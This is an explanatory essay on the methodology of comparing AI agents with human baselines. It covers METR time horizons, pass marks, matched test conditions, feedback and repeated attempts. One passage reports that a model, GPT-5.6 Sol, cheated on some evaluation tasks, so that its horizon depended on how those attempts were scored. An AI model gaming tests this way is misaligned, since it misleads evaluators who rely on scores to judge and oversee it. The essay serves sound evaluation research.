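Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the task's human time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The researchers take t from people and choose h and β to fit the agent's successes and failures on all the tasks. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

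The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average is 70 minutes because it gives more weight to the slowest person.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of five hours and a β of 0.86. On the 60-minute task, ln 300 − ln 60 is about 1.61. Multiplying by β gives 1.38, and σ(1.38) is 0.80, so the agent should succeed 80% of the time. On a 25-hour task the sign is reversed and the probability is 20%. This β is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. A five-hour horizon means that the agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take people five hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours or that it can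 be trusted with a five-hour job.

METR published its latest evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about one human working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months.

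The human times behind this scale become less certain as agents improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes this problem for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed the human time for many of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are also estimates. A horizon of a week therefore rests largely on researchers' estimates of how long people would take, with few actual measurements.

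Near the limit of the task collection, a scoring decision can change the horizon more than any plausible error in human times. Metavert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

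Errors in the human times also blur the relationship between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. For an agent that passes most of the available tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so the agent's 50% horizon is overestimated. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The 80% horizons would probably rise, perhaps by 20%.

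Leaving out people's failures instead lowers the estimated time horizons, because the times of those who succeeded probably understate how long a typical skilled person would need. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

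The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of these checks. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon h becomes ch, and log(ch) = log c + log h, so the trend line shifts up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error depended on task length, for instance if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

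The scale depends on which people are timed, even when the timing is accurate. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times. A task that takes a maintainer an hour could therefore be rated as more than a day's work, and an agent's horizon would be longer if it were based on contractors' times.

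Equal ratios on the scale don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some apparent bursts of progress may just be systems moving through a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

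### A pass mark set at the human average

METR's formula needs a success or a failure for every attempt, but some tasks produce a score with no obvious pass mark. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven machine-learning research tasks that last eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues set each task's pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. An agent that reaches this mark is counted as succeeding on a task with a human time of eight hours.

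When the pass mark is the average human score, many of the people whose scores were averaged will have missed it. If their scores are spread evenly around the average, half of them fail. An uneven spread can make the mark much harder to reach. If five skilled people score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the mark is 0.6, and four of them miss it because the one high score raises the average. Using the median would avoid this.

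The eight hours on RE-Bench are also the time that everyone had, including those who finished below the pass mark, whereas the human times for METR's other tasks normally come from people who succeeded.

A pass mark also discards information about how well the agent did. With the mark at 0.60, an agent that scores 0.59 on every attempt has a success rate of 0%, and one that scores 0.61 has a success rate of 100%. An agent that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 has a success rate of 50%, although its average score of 0.50 is lower than that of the other two agents. A small improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability, while a large improvement above the mark does not change the success rate.

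Kwa and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with continuous scores. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model they tested, was still above the long-run trend, so the pass marks were not what put it there. RE-Bench supplied only 7 of their 170 tasks, but few tasks took eight hours or more, so its pass marks could have had a disproportionate effect on the strongest agents' results.

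## What "identical conditions" means

A human score can serve as a reference point for an agent's score only if both took the same test. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, people did the six Playroom tasks under the same conditions as the agent. This statement comes just after the explanation that the players received no feedback on outcomes, so it may refer to little more than the instructions, the scoring rules and the lack of feedback. The conditions can't have been identical in every respect, because a person looks at a screen and types on a keyboard, whereas the agent receives arrays of numbers and picks whole words from a list.

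### Seven conditions that researchers can match

Researchers can try to match the instruction, the observations, the controls, the tools, the time, the number of attempts and the scorer.

Instructions are identical only if both performers get the same words, examples and background. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a comparison that did not meet this condition. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences without any introduction. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human experiment.

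Identical observations would give both performers the same information in the same form. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts how DeepMind moved closer to this with AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar beat two professional players in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game hides from everyone. Human players see only the part of the map that their camera shows. DeepMind then made the agent move a camera too, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. The earlier wins may have depended partly on seeing more than the opponent, though one match isn't enough to establish that the camera caused the defeat.

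Controls are identical if both performers can take the same actions with the same speed and precision. The Playroom came close: people and the agent steered the robot with the same mouse movements, walking keys and grab command, and the agent produced 15 actions per second. The controls of OpenAI's agent for the team game *Dota 2* were much less like a human's. It issued a command by specifying an ability, a target, an offset and a delay, while a human player needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. OpenAI set the agent's reaction time to 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a human, but one AI researcher still saw it interrupt spells in ways that seemed impossible for a person.

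Tools include reference works, scratch paper and software assistants. Matching tools means that both performers have a given tool or neither does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used a database of openings and endgames when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most competitions forbid human players to use such a database.

To match the time given to people and agents, researchers have to decide what the clock should measure. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents took ten behavioural experiments through a web browser. The software had to send a screenshot to the model and wait for an answer for every response, so agents took up to about ten times as long as people. The researchers switched off the deadlines for individual responses so that a trial would not count as missed just because the model was slow. They kept a limit of 30 minutes and 500 steps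 per experiment, which mattered little. Of the 233 sessions that failed a completion check, only 31 had reached either limit, and most of the others ended because the agent wrongly declared the experiment finished.

Attempts match only if both performers get the same number of tries and the same rule decides which try counts. The Playroom questions meet this condition because the first message ends the episode, whether a person or an agent sends it.

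The Playroom also used the same scoring program for everyone, but the same program can affect people and agents differently. The agent answers with words from a vocabulary of about 550, so it can't misspell "purple", while a person who does loses the point unless the program corrects typing errors.

### Literal identity or fair constraints

Some researchers want people and agents to have exactly the same inputs and limits. If only the performer differs, any difference in scores must come from the performer, and nobody can choose conditions that suit one side. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the two tests as closely as possible, down to the individual trials. This is easy in many scripted tasks, because software can generate the same room for a person and an agent, so neither gets easier rooms by luck. But the framework also recommends taking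 each performer's strengths and weaknesses into account, which can conflict with exact matching.

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that conditions should be fair to each kind of performer. He drew on the distinction between performance and competence in linguistics and psychology. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without being competent by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

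Applied to people and machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers observe performance, but many of their conclusions are about competence.
2. Performance also depends on things outside the competence in question, such as eyesight, typing speed or familiarity with the format.
3. The same condition can hinder one kind of performer and leave another unaffected.
4. Two equally competent performers can therefore get different scores under identical conditions.
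5. A comparison of competence should therefore use conditions that hinder both performers to a similar degree, even if the conditions themselves differ.

*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's advice as limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and fitting the task to the species that performs it. AlphaStar's camera limits a machine like a human. Researchers who study animals call this kind of test a species-fair comparison. In the mirror test, for example, they look for signs of self-recognition by marking an animal's body and seeing whether it removes the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

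Language models provide evidence that the same condition can hinder some performers more than others. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. They asked the models which sentence was better and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The probabilities often showed more grammatical knowledge than the answers did. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand that most people would hardly notice.

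The argument is strong if researchers want to know about competence. An employer deciding whether to use an agent wants to know how well it will perform with the software and deadlines it will actually have. For that purpose, an agent's inhuman speed may be an advantage worth counting. Canaan and colleagues cite a similar defence of AlphaStar, that an agent meant to lead to solutions for real-world problems should exploit its strengths.

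### Can researchers adjust the conditions to get the result they want?

Researchers can misuse the freedom that Firestone's position gives them. After any disappointing result, someone can name a condition that held the performer back and ask for another test without it. A dispute about letter puzzles shows the problem. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a programming tool. If every failure can be explained away like this, no result could show that a model lacks an ability.

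But such an explanation can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, models that can use a programming tool to count should solve the scrambled puzzles. If they still fail, counting was not the main problem. Millière and Rathkopf add that a condition is an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers can limit their remaining freedom over which adjustments to make by choosing them before seeing the results, offering equivalent ones to people and models, and reporting scores with and without them.

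These precautions answer most of the objection, but researchers still have to judge which skills count as part of the ability they are testing. People also have to keep track of positions in a scrambled alphabet, although they can look back at it on the page. Whether this counts as part of reasoning by analogy depends on how researchers define the ability, so they should define it before the test.

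### Anthropocentric bias

Conditions that suit people can easily seem neutral to test designers. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study in which this human point of reference affected how researchers interpreted their results. Millière and Rathkopf argue more broadly that researchers often suspect a language model's success was a trick, but rarely consider that its failure might be misleading too. Psychologists accept both possibilities in people, who can succeed without competence and fail despite having it.

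They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight", and extra demands are only one factor that researchers can overlook. A model may also have too little computation. Some models fail a problem when limited to a short chain of reasoning but solve it when allowed a longer one, much as a student may need pen and paper for a sum. In other cases, one process inside the model interferes with another. Researchers found that a network trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, had formed a general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

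The other bias they describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a machine has an ability because it works differently from a person. The scoring program in a scripted task checks the result and not the method, which largely protects against this bias but not against auxiliary oversight.

Researchers can use a human baseline as long as they don't treat a lower score as proof that the agent lacks the ability altogether. One could object that people are the right yardstick, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human data. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for the search for abilities in models, but not as a definition of what counts as an ability.

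Bias can also come from overestimating what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated standard of human competence. Measuring people is the best remedy. In the Playroom baseline, people failed 35% of the time at putting one object near another, which few readers would have guessed.

### Whether a comparison can be completely fair

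Canaan and colleagues divide fairness in games into seven dimensions. Input and output fairness concern what the performers observe and what they can do, and knowledge fairness concerns aids such as opening books. Experience fairness depends on whether both have played equally long. Compute fairness depends on whether they have equal computing power, which has no good common unit. Energy use is a candidate, but the energy a brain uses for chess is hard to separate from the energy it uses to keep the body alive. Psychological fairness depends on whether both are subject to fear and fatigue. Common-sense fairness depends on whether both know, for instance, that dragons tend to be dangerous and coins worth collecting. In 2019, such knowledge gave people a large advantage.

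Organisers of contests between people mainly regulate inputs and outputs, for example with weight classes and bans on certain drugs. They treat knowledge, calculation and steady nerves as part of a player's skill, though the same strengths can look unfair in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues argue that attempts to remove every advantage lead to absurd results. If people may use any aid that the machine has, a human player could copy moves from the same program. If the machine must give up everything that looks like mere calculation, it has no way to play. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

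They don't conclude that comparisons are worthless. Some differences hardly matter. For example, a human assistant placed the stones for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Giving the program a camera and a robotic arm would not have improved its play or made the match fairer. For scripted tasks, it is usually enough to say which conditions were the same and to test the differences most likely to affect the result.

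### Should people see the Playroom in 96 × 72 pixels?

In the Playroom, the difference most worth testing is between what people saw and what the agent saw. The agent received colour images of 96 × 72 pixels, or 6,912 pixels in all. An ordinary 1920 × 1080 screen has 300 times as many.

People recorded the training sessions using a web page with a first-person camera view, a chat box and a meter showing the time left. The paper's description of this page does not give the camera view's resolution, and its account of the scripted tasks does not specify whether the players used the same page. If they did, they could see the time left, which was missing from the agent's inputs.

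A rough calculation shows how much the resolution could matter. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees from left to right. A toy 30 centimetres wide, seen from d metres away, then has a width in pixels of

96 × 0.3 / (2d × tan 30°) ≈ 25/d

That is about 12 pixels at two metres but three at eight metres, and the rooms' longest walls were between six and ten metres. Three pixels may be enough to show a colour, but not to tell a rubber duck from a teddy bear. The agent can walk closer, but that takes time.

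On the literal view, people should therefore play with the agent's images. But this doesn't settle how to display them. At its original size, the image would be as small as a stamp on most screens. Enlarging it produces either coarse squares or a blur, and objects may be easier to recognise in one than in the other. Identical images could also put people at a disadvantage, because the agent had learned from hundreds of thousands of sessions at this resolution, while the players would be seeing such images for the first time.

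Researchers should give people a clear picture if they want to know how well people do the task with normal vision, and the same information as the agent if they want to know how well the agent uses it. Running both versions would be better still. People counted objects correctly 85% of the time and the agent 28%. If people's score fell to 60% with the small images, the images would account for 25 points of the 57-point gap, leaving 32. If it stayed at 85%, the images would contain enough information and the agent would be failing to use it. An agent retrained on sharper images might gain more or less than 25 points, so researchers would need to test that separately.

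Image quality may also have affected what the agent learned. If the people who recorded the training sessions had a sharper view, some of their actions depended on details missing from the agent's images. For example, a person might walk straight to a duck on the far side of the room, and the agent would have to learn from that recording without being able to make out the duck.

### Human baselines in three recent tests

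Tests published in 2026 show how differently researchers handle these choices. The most indirect approach is to borrow the human results. No person has completed *CogArena*'s versions of its ten experiments. Of its 31 human baselines for accuracy, 24 come from data that the original studies had released. The scoring formula is

score = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

where x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that the agent matched the average participant. In the sessions with enough data to analyse, agents averaged 0.345, compared with 0.159 for a program that pressed random keys.

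The gap between 0.345 and 0.5 may partly reflect differences between the new experiments and the old ones. In one experiment, participants must judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, but the agents saw single screenshots, which contain no motion. Any response deadlines in the original studies also applied only to people. Fernandez and colleagues therefore make no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena. Their results allow comparisons between models, and between models and random key presses. The results are also better evidence of an effect's direction, such as whether accuracy rises when the dots are easier to read, than of its size. People can already take the same experiments on the website, so the researchers only need to recruit participants to get a direct human baseline.

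Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recruited people specifically for *AppSci-Bench*. Each of its seven tasks involves interviewing a simulated customer and then building an AI agent for a business job, such as checking invoices. Two people independently attempted each task, with the same simulated customer, development environment and scoring as the AI system. They had a flexible limit of four hours, while the AI had three hours. They could also use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. The AI system used the same model in a harness the researchers wrote.

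| Task | Human attempts | Human mean | AI mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
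| Banking customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the tasks, people working with Opus 4.8 scored 0.58 and Opus 4.8 alone scored 0.54. This comparison can help estimate how much a person adds, but it is little evidence of what people could do without AI. People contributed partly by asking better questions. They obtained 83% of the requirements that the simulated customer held back until asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone.

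Even that estimate is uncertain because the harnesses differed. On a stricter measure, the lowest result of three builds, the newer model Claude Opus 5 scored 82% on the invoice task in Claude Code and 26% in the researchers' harness. Part of the human lead on invoices may therefore come from Claude Code. The researchers also ran Opus 4.8 by itself in Claude Code for another analysis, and those runs would be a better comparison for the human attempts. The AI means also have an advantage because they include only successful builds.

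Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, put much tighter limits on people. AblateCell is an AI system that gets published models of cell biology running, then removes or changes parts of them to see which ones matter. Six experts did the same work without reference materials, with two hours per task and at most five debugging attempts per experiment. The AI system could consult a database built from research papers and code, and it could keep debugging until it reached its own iteration limit. It completed 88.9% of the work from start to finish, compared with 59.0% for the experts.

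The database explains much of the difference. Removing it cut the system's success rate to 70.2% and its lead from 29.9 points to 11.2. The limit on debugging may account for some of the rest. The experiment shows that the complete system outperformed experts working under something like exam conditions, but not how experts would do in their normal work, where they can read the documentation and keep trying. The system's average time of 45 minutes is also not directly comparable with the experts' two hours, because the 45 minutes exclude time spent training and running the biological models.

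A record of how each human attempt ended would show how much the limits mattered. Looser limits would probably have raised the 59.0% if most failed attempts ended at the fifth debugging try or the two-hour mark, but would have made little difference if the experts had given up earlier.

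## People who are not told whether they succeeded

During the test, neither the Playroom players nor the agent learned whether they had completed a task. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains, however, that the researchers had followed the agent's scores throughout training and used them to decide which version to keep, while the people had only their own idea of what "near" means. Whether the comparison was fair therefore depends on how much the players and the agent could each have found out about the scoring rule, and how.

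### What counts as feedback

Outcome feedback is information about whether an attempt succeeded or how it scored. Its simplest form is a message such as "right" or "wrong", which doesn't explain what went wrong. Someone who leaves a ball 1.3 metres from the bed and reads "wrong" might think they had picked the wrong ball. A more detailed message would give the distance. *Prediction and final temporal errors are used for trial-to-trial motor corrections* reports eye-movement experiments that used both forms. In one condition participants learned only whether they had hit the target, and in the other they saw the size of their timing error.

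A visible score can fall between these two. In a pointing experiment described in *Knowing Each Random Error of Our Ways, but Hardly Correcting for It*, people earned 100 points for landing within one centimetre of a line, 50 for landing within two and 25 for landing within three. From the score, they could tell roughly how far off they were, but not on which side of the line.

An agent's reward in training can be the same number as a person's score, but training software uses it to change the agent's policy directly, whereas a person has to notice the score, interpret it and decide whether to care. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* compares how well people and agents uncover the red tiles on a 7 × 7 grid while clicking on as few blue ones as possible. The 800 participants saw points that resembled the agents' reward, but the points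 were not worth any money and, unlike the agents, the participants had no training on the tasks.

People also see the effects of their own actions. Researchers can remove this information too. In the pointing experiment, special glasses blocked people's view as soon as their hand started to move. The Playroom players could always see where the ball was. They could check their work against their own idea of "near", but not against the program's.

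### What the end of an episode reveals

A player may also learn something when an episode stops early. The Playroom's rules on early stopping vary, as the table shows for five of the six tasks.

| Task | What ends the episode before time runs out | What the player can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The two objects come within a metre of each other | The attempt succeeded |
| Lift | The player picks up a right or a wrong object | The attempt is over, for better or worse |
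| Colour, existence, count | The player gives any answer | Nothing about whether the answer was right |

If the players' episodes ended as the agent's did, the positioning task gave them a strong hint about whether they had succeeded. Even a brief approach counts as success, so a successful episode would often end as the player walked up to the bed, still holding the ball. A player who had time to put the ball down and look around could conclude that it was not close enough yet. After a few episodes, an attentive player could work out roughly how close it had to be.

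Yet people did worst on positioning, with 65%. They may not have noticed the hint, or their episodes may have ended differently. Even fewer first placements may have been close enough, and the hint may have helped people correct some of the others. A record of what players did after first putting the object down would distinguish these explanations.

The agent could make less use of the same hint, so ending episodes the same way for people and agents can give people an advantage. The agent's policy was fixed during the test, so it could not learn the limit from one episode and apply it in the next unless its memory carried over. Within an episode, it could respond to the episode not ending only if the human recordings had taught it to. Those recordings stopped shortly after success, so they probably contained few examples of someone going back to a job they had thought was finished.

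To withhold feedback completely, researchers would have to run every episode for the full two minutes and score it without showing the score. A player who finished in 20 seconds would have to wait for the remaining time. A button marked "finished" would save time without revealing whether the player had succeeded, as long as the program accepted good and bad placements alike.

### What feedback does for people

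For about a century, psychologists have studied how telling people how they are doing affects their performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average performer to about the 66th percentile of people without feedback. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse.

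One theory is that feedback works by redirecting attention to the details of the task, to how hard one is trying, or to oneself and what the result implies about one's abilities. In this theory, feedback helps less the closer attention moves to the self. A player who reads "wrong" after a placement that looks good might try to work out the rule, but might also decide that they are bad at games. Researchers therefore can't assume that people will score higher with feedback than without it.

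When feedback does help on a scripted task, the most obvious reason is that it reveals the scoring rule. The closest parallel to the positioning task is *Factors Affecting the Perception of Interobject Distances in Virtual Environments*. Participants moved around a simple virtual space and repeatedly estimated the distances between objects, which they generally overestimated. Corrective feedback and the width of the camera view affected accuracy the most, and estimates were nearly correct when people had both feedback and an 80-degree view.

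The problem in the Playroom is that players didn't know there was a one-metre limit. Overestimating distances would not by itself make them fail, because a player who knew about the limit would put the ball closer than necessary and pass. Telling a player "wrong" once might be enough to solve the problem. The rule doesn't penalise putting the ball too close, so the player could push it against the bed from then on, which should usually work.

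Players would learn less from feedback in the other tasks. Someone who answers "turquoise" and reads "wrong" may switch to plainer words such as "blue" in later rooms. In the counting task, the rule is already clear, and knowing the number of ducks in one room doesn't help a player predict the number in the next. At most, feedback might lead a player to look around the corner before answering. If feedback raised scores on positioning and colour but not on counting, unclear rules would be a likely cause of the original failures.

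Feedback can also help people correct a mistake before an attempt is over. In the tile task, each click reveals a colour, and the player can change plans at once. A Playroom player can also see immediately that the robot has grabbed the wrong toy, but by then the lifting rule has ended the episode. To correct a bad placement, the player must notice it in time, and a message such as "still too far away" would make that easy. But the player could then simply search for the right distance, so the task would be much less a test of whether they understand the instruction.

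If the message arrives only after the episode, people can still use it in later episodes if their errors have a consistent cause. *Knowing Each Random Error of Our Ways, but Hardly Correcting for It* found that people often knew which way they had missed but made little use of this. It describes this as optimal, because a random miss to the left is no reason to aim further right next time. In the Playroom, people would benefit from correcting a habit of stopping 1.3 metres from the bed, but not from adjusting for an occasional slip of the mouse. Feedback on past attempts should therefore reduce failures caused by misunderstanding the rule more than failures caused by clumsiness.

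Finally, feedback can keep people trying. The best evidence comes from feedback that contains no useful information. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* concerns people's tendency to overlook things they rarely encounter, such as a weapon in a luggage scan. In one experiment, the researchers told 20 people after every block of trials that they were making more errors than most others, regardless of how they had done. For example, they reported that most people wrongly saw a target in 5% of the trials without one, and that the participant had done so in 18%. The false feedback reduced the tendency even though the invented figures could not help anybody find a target, so extra care or effort is the likely reason.

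More care can also take more time. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports that people became slower when researchers gave them brief spells of feedback at moments when their performance suggested they were about to make mistakes. In the Playroom, slowing down might help a player who tends to grab the wrong toy, but it could hurt in the "go" task, where the time limit is only 30 seconds.

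### How much a second and third attempt add

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's scores rise when they can try again. It used the original ARC, a set of 800 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation that the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. The researchers recruited 1,729 people online and usually gave each person five puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit. After each attempt, participants learned only whether their answer was right.

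| Attempts allowed | 400 training puzzles | 400 evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The evaluation puzzles were harder, but in both sets a second attempt raised the success rate by more than 12 percentage points and a third raised it by about four more. On the training puzzles, about 32% of people who had got a puzzle wrong once solved it at the second attempt (12.7/40.1), and about 13% of those who had got it wrong twice solved it at the third.

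The same people can therefore have a baseline of 48% or 64% on the same puzzles, depending on how many attempts are counted. The number of attempts matters much less if the question is whether anyone can solve a puzzle. For 95.8% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one person succeeded on the first attempt, and for 98.8%, at least one person succeeded within three.

These gains combine the effects of feedback and of having more attempts. To separate them, researchers would need a second group who could submit three answers without learning whether any was right. Some people in that group would probably submit the same answer three times. Even with feedback, about 8% of wrong second and third answers repeated an earlier one before LeGris and colleagues blocked repeats partway through the experiment.

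The first-attempt scores also come from people who had received feedback. Every participant had solved a practice puzzle, and by the fifth puzzle they had also seen whether their answers to the previous four were correct. This feedback could not reveal the next transformation, but participants could learn from it to check the size of their grid or to take the examples more seriously.

Dropouts make the scores less certain. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation puzzles, 242 did not finish. The three-attempt score would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. The gain from extra attempts is more certain, since the score rises by 14.3 points between one attempt and three under either assumption.

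LeGris and colleagues also compared people with two AI systems from 2024, which newer ones have since surpassed. On the evaluation puzzles, a second attempt raised people's score by 25.9% relative to their first attempt, but raised the score of a system built on GPT-4o by only 9.1%. The researchers concluded that people learn better from minimal feedback. But the system generated about 8,000 candidate programs and submitted the two answers with the most votes, so it had chosen its second answer in advance, whereas people chose theirs after learning that their first was wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't test how well the system would have used feedback.

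Extra attempts would make some Playroom tasks too easy to guess. On the existence question, a player who says "yes" and is told this is wrong can get the second attempt right without looking at the room. The answer to the counting question is usually zero, one or two, so three guesses would nearly always be enough. A lucky guess is very unlikely in ARC, where each answer is a whole grid of colours. For short questions, players should get one attempt per room, followed by feedback, and then try again in a new room.

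### Four ways to pair people with agents

People may or may not be told whether they succeeded, and an agent's training may or may not include reward from the scoring program used in the test, so there are four possible comparisons.

| People | Agent | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | No reward from the scorer | How well each carries out the instruction as they understand it |
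| No feedback | Reward from the scorer | Human understanding of the instruction against an agent that has practised the rule |
| Feedback | No reward from the scorer | People who have practised the rule against an agent that has not |
| Feedback | Reward from the scorer | How well each can satisfy the rule after a chance to learn it |

The Playroom comparison belongs in the first row, although the agent's developers also used the scores in other ways. The tile experiment is closer to the second row. Its participants saw points but had no training on the tasks, while the agents learned from reward. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA, where it learned from the Gemini model's scores, also fits the second row. LeGris and colleagues' comparison with the GPT-4o system belongs in the third row. The 2015 Atari comparison comes close to the fourth row, since the tester practised games that display a score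 and the agent learned from the points, although they practised for very different lengths of time.

All four comparisons can look the same during the test. Researchers can give a person and an agent the same rooms and instructions and tell neither of them how they did. But if the agent has already made a million attempts under the scoring rule, the two still bring unequal knowledge to the test.

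A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let c be the probability that a performer manages to do what they intend, and let f be the probability that their intention fits the scoring rule. If the two are independent and the program never passes a failed action, the success rate is

s = c × f

Suppose a person can put the ball where they want it 95% of the time, but their idea of "near" fits the rule only 68% of the time. Their score is 0.95 × 0.68, or about 0.65. An agent manages the same action only 70% of the time but has learned the rule perfectly, so its score is 0.70. The agent scores higher although the person is much better at moving objects.

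| | Ordinary idea of "near" (f = 0.68) | Knows the rule (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Person (c = 0.95) | 65% | 95% |
| Agent (c = 0.70) | 48% | 70% |

The person leads by 17 points if neither knows the rule, by 25 if both know it, and by 47 if only the person knows it. Results for the same two performers can therefore range from a small win for the agent to a large one for the person. Even imperfect feedback could reverse the agent's win, because the person would overtake the agent once f rose above 0.70/0.95, or about 74%.

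A score without feedback is also hard to interpret. In the model, a person with c = 0.68 and f = 0.95 would score 65% too, but would need better controls or more practice instead of a clearer instruction. Researchers would need a second measurement to tell the two cases apart.

### How probe scores shaped the Playroom agent

The Playroom agent received no reward from the scripted tasks. The reward used in part of its training came from a separate network that judged whether the agent's behaviour looked human. However, the researchers did use the scripted scores to select agents. They trained two copies of each agent variant from different random starting points, then used each copy's combined score on the six scripted tasks to choose between the copies and decide when to stop training.

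Choosing an agent by its score can inflate that score, because the best-looking version may only have been lucky. Luck can add more when the researchers compare more versions. Suppose they compared 40 equally good versions, two seeds at 20 stopping points each, on 1,000 episodes of every task. Each version's average over the six tasks would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest version would on average look about 1.3 points better than it was. Scoring the chosen version again on new episodes would remove this inflation.

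The other effect would remain even with new episodes. Some versions may fit the scoring rules better than others, for instance because they happen to stop a little closer to the bed. Choosing the highest-scoring version favours such habits even though they were not learned from reward. The human equivalent would be to test two players at several stages of practice and report only the best result.

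In the published comparison, people scored 28 points more than the agent on positioning, and choosing between two seeds and a number of stopping points is unlikely to have closed much of that gap. The choice would matter more for an agent that finished two points ahead of people.

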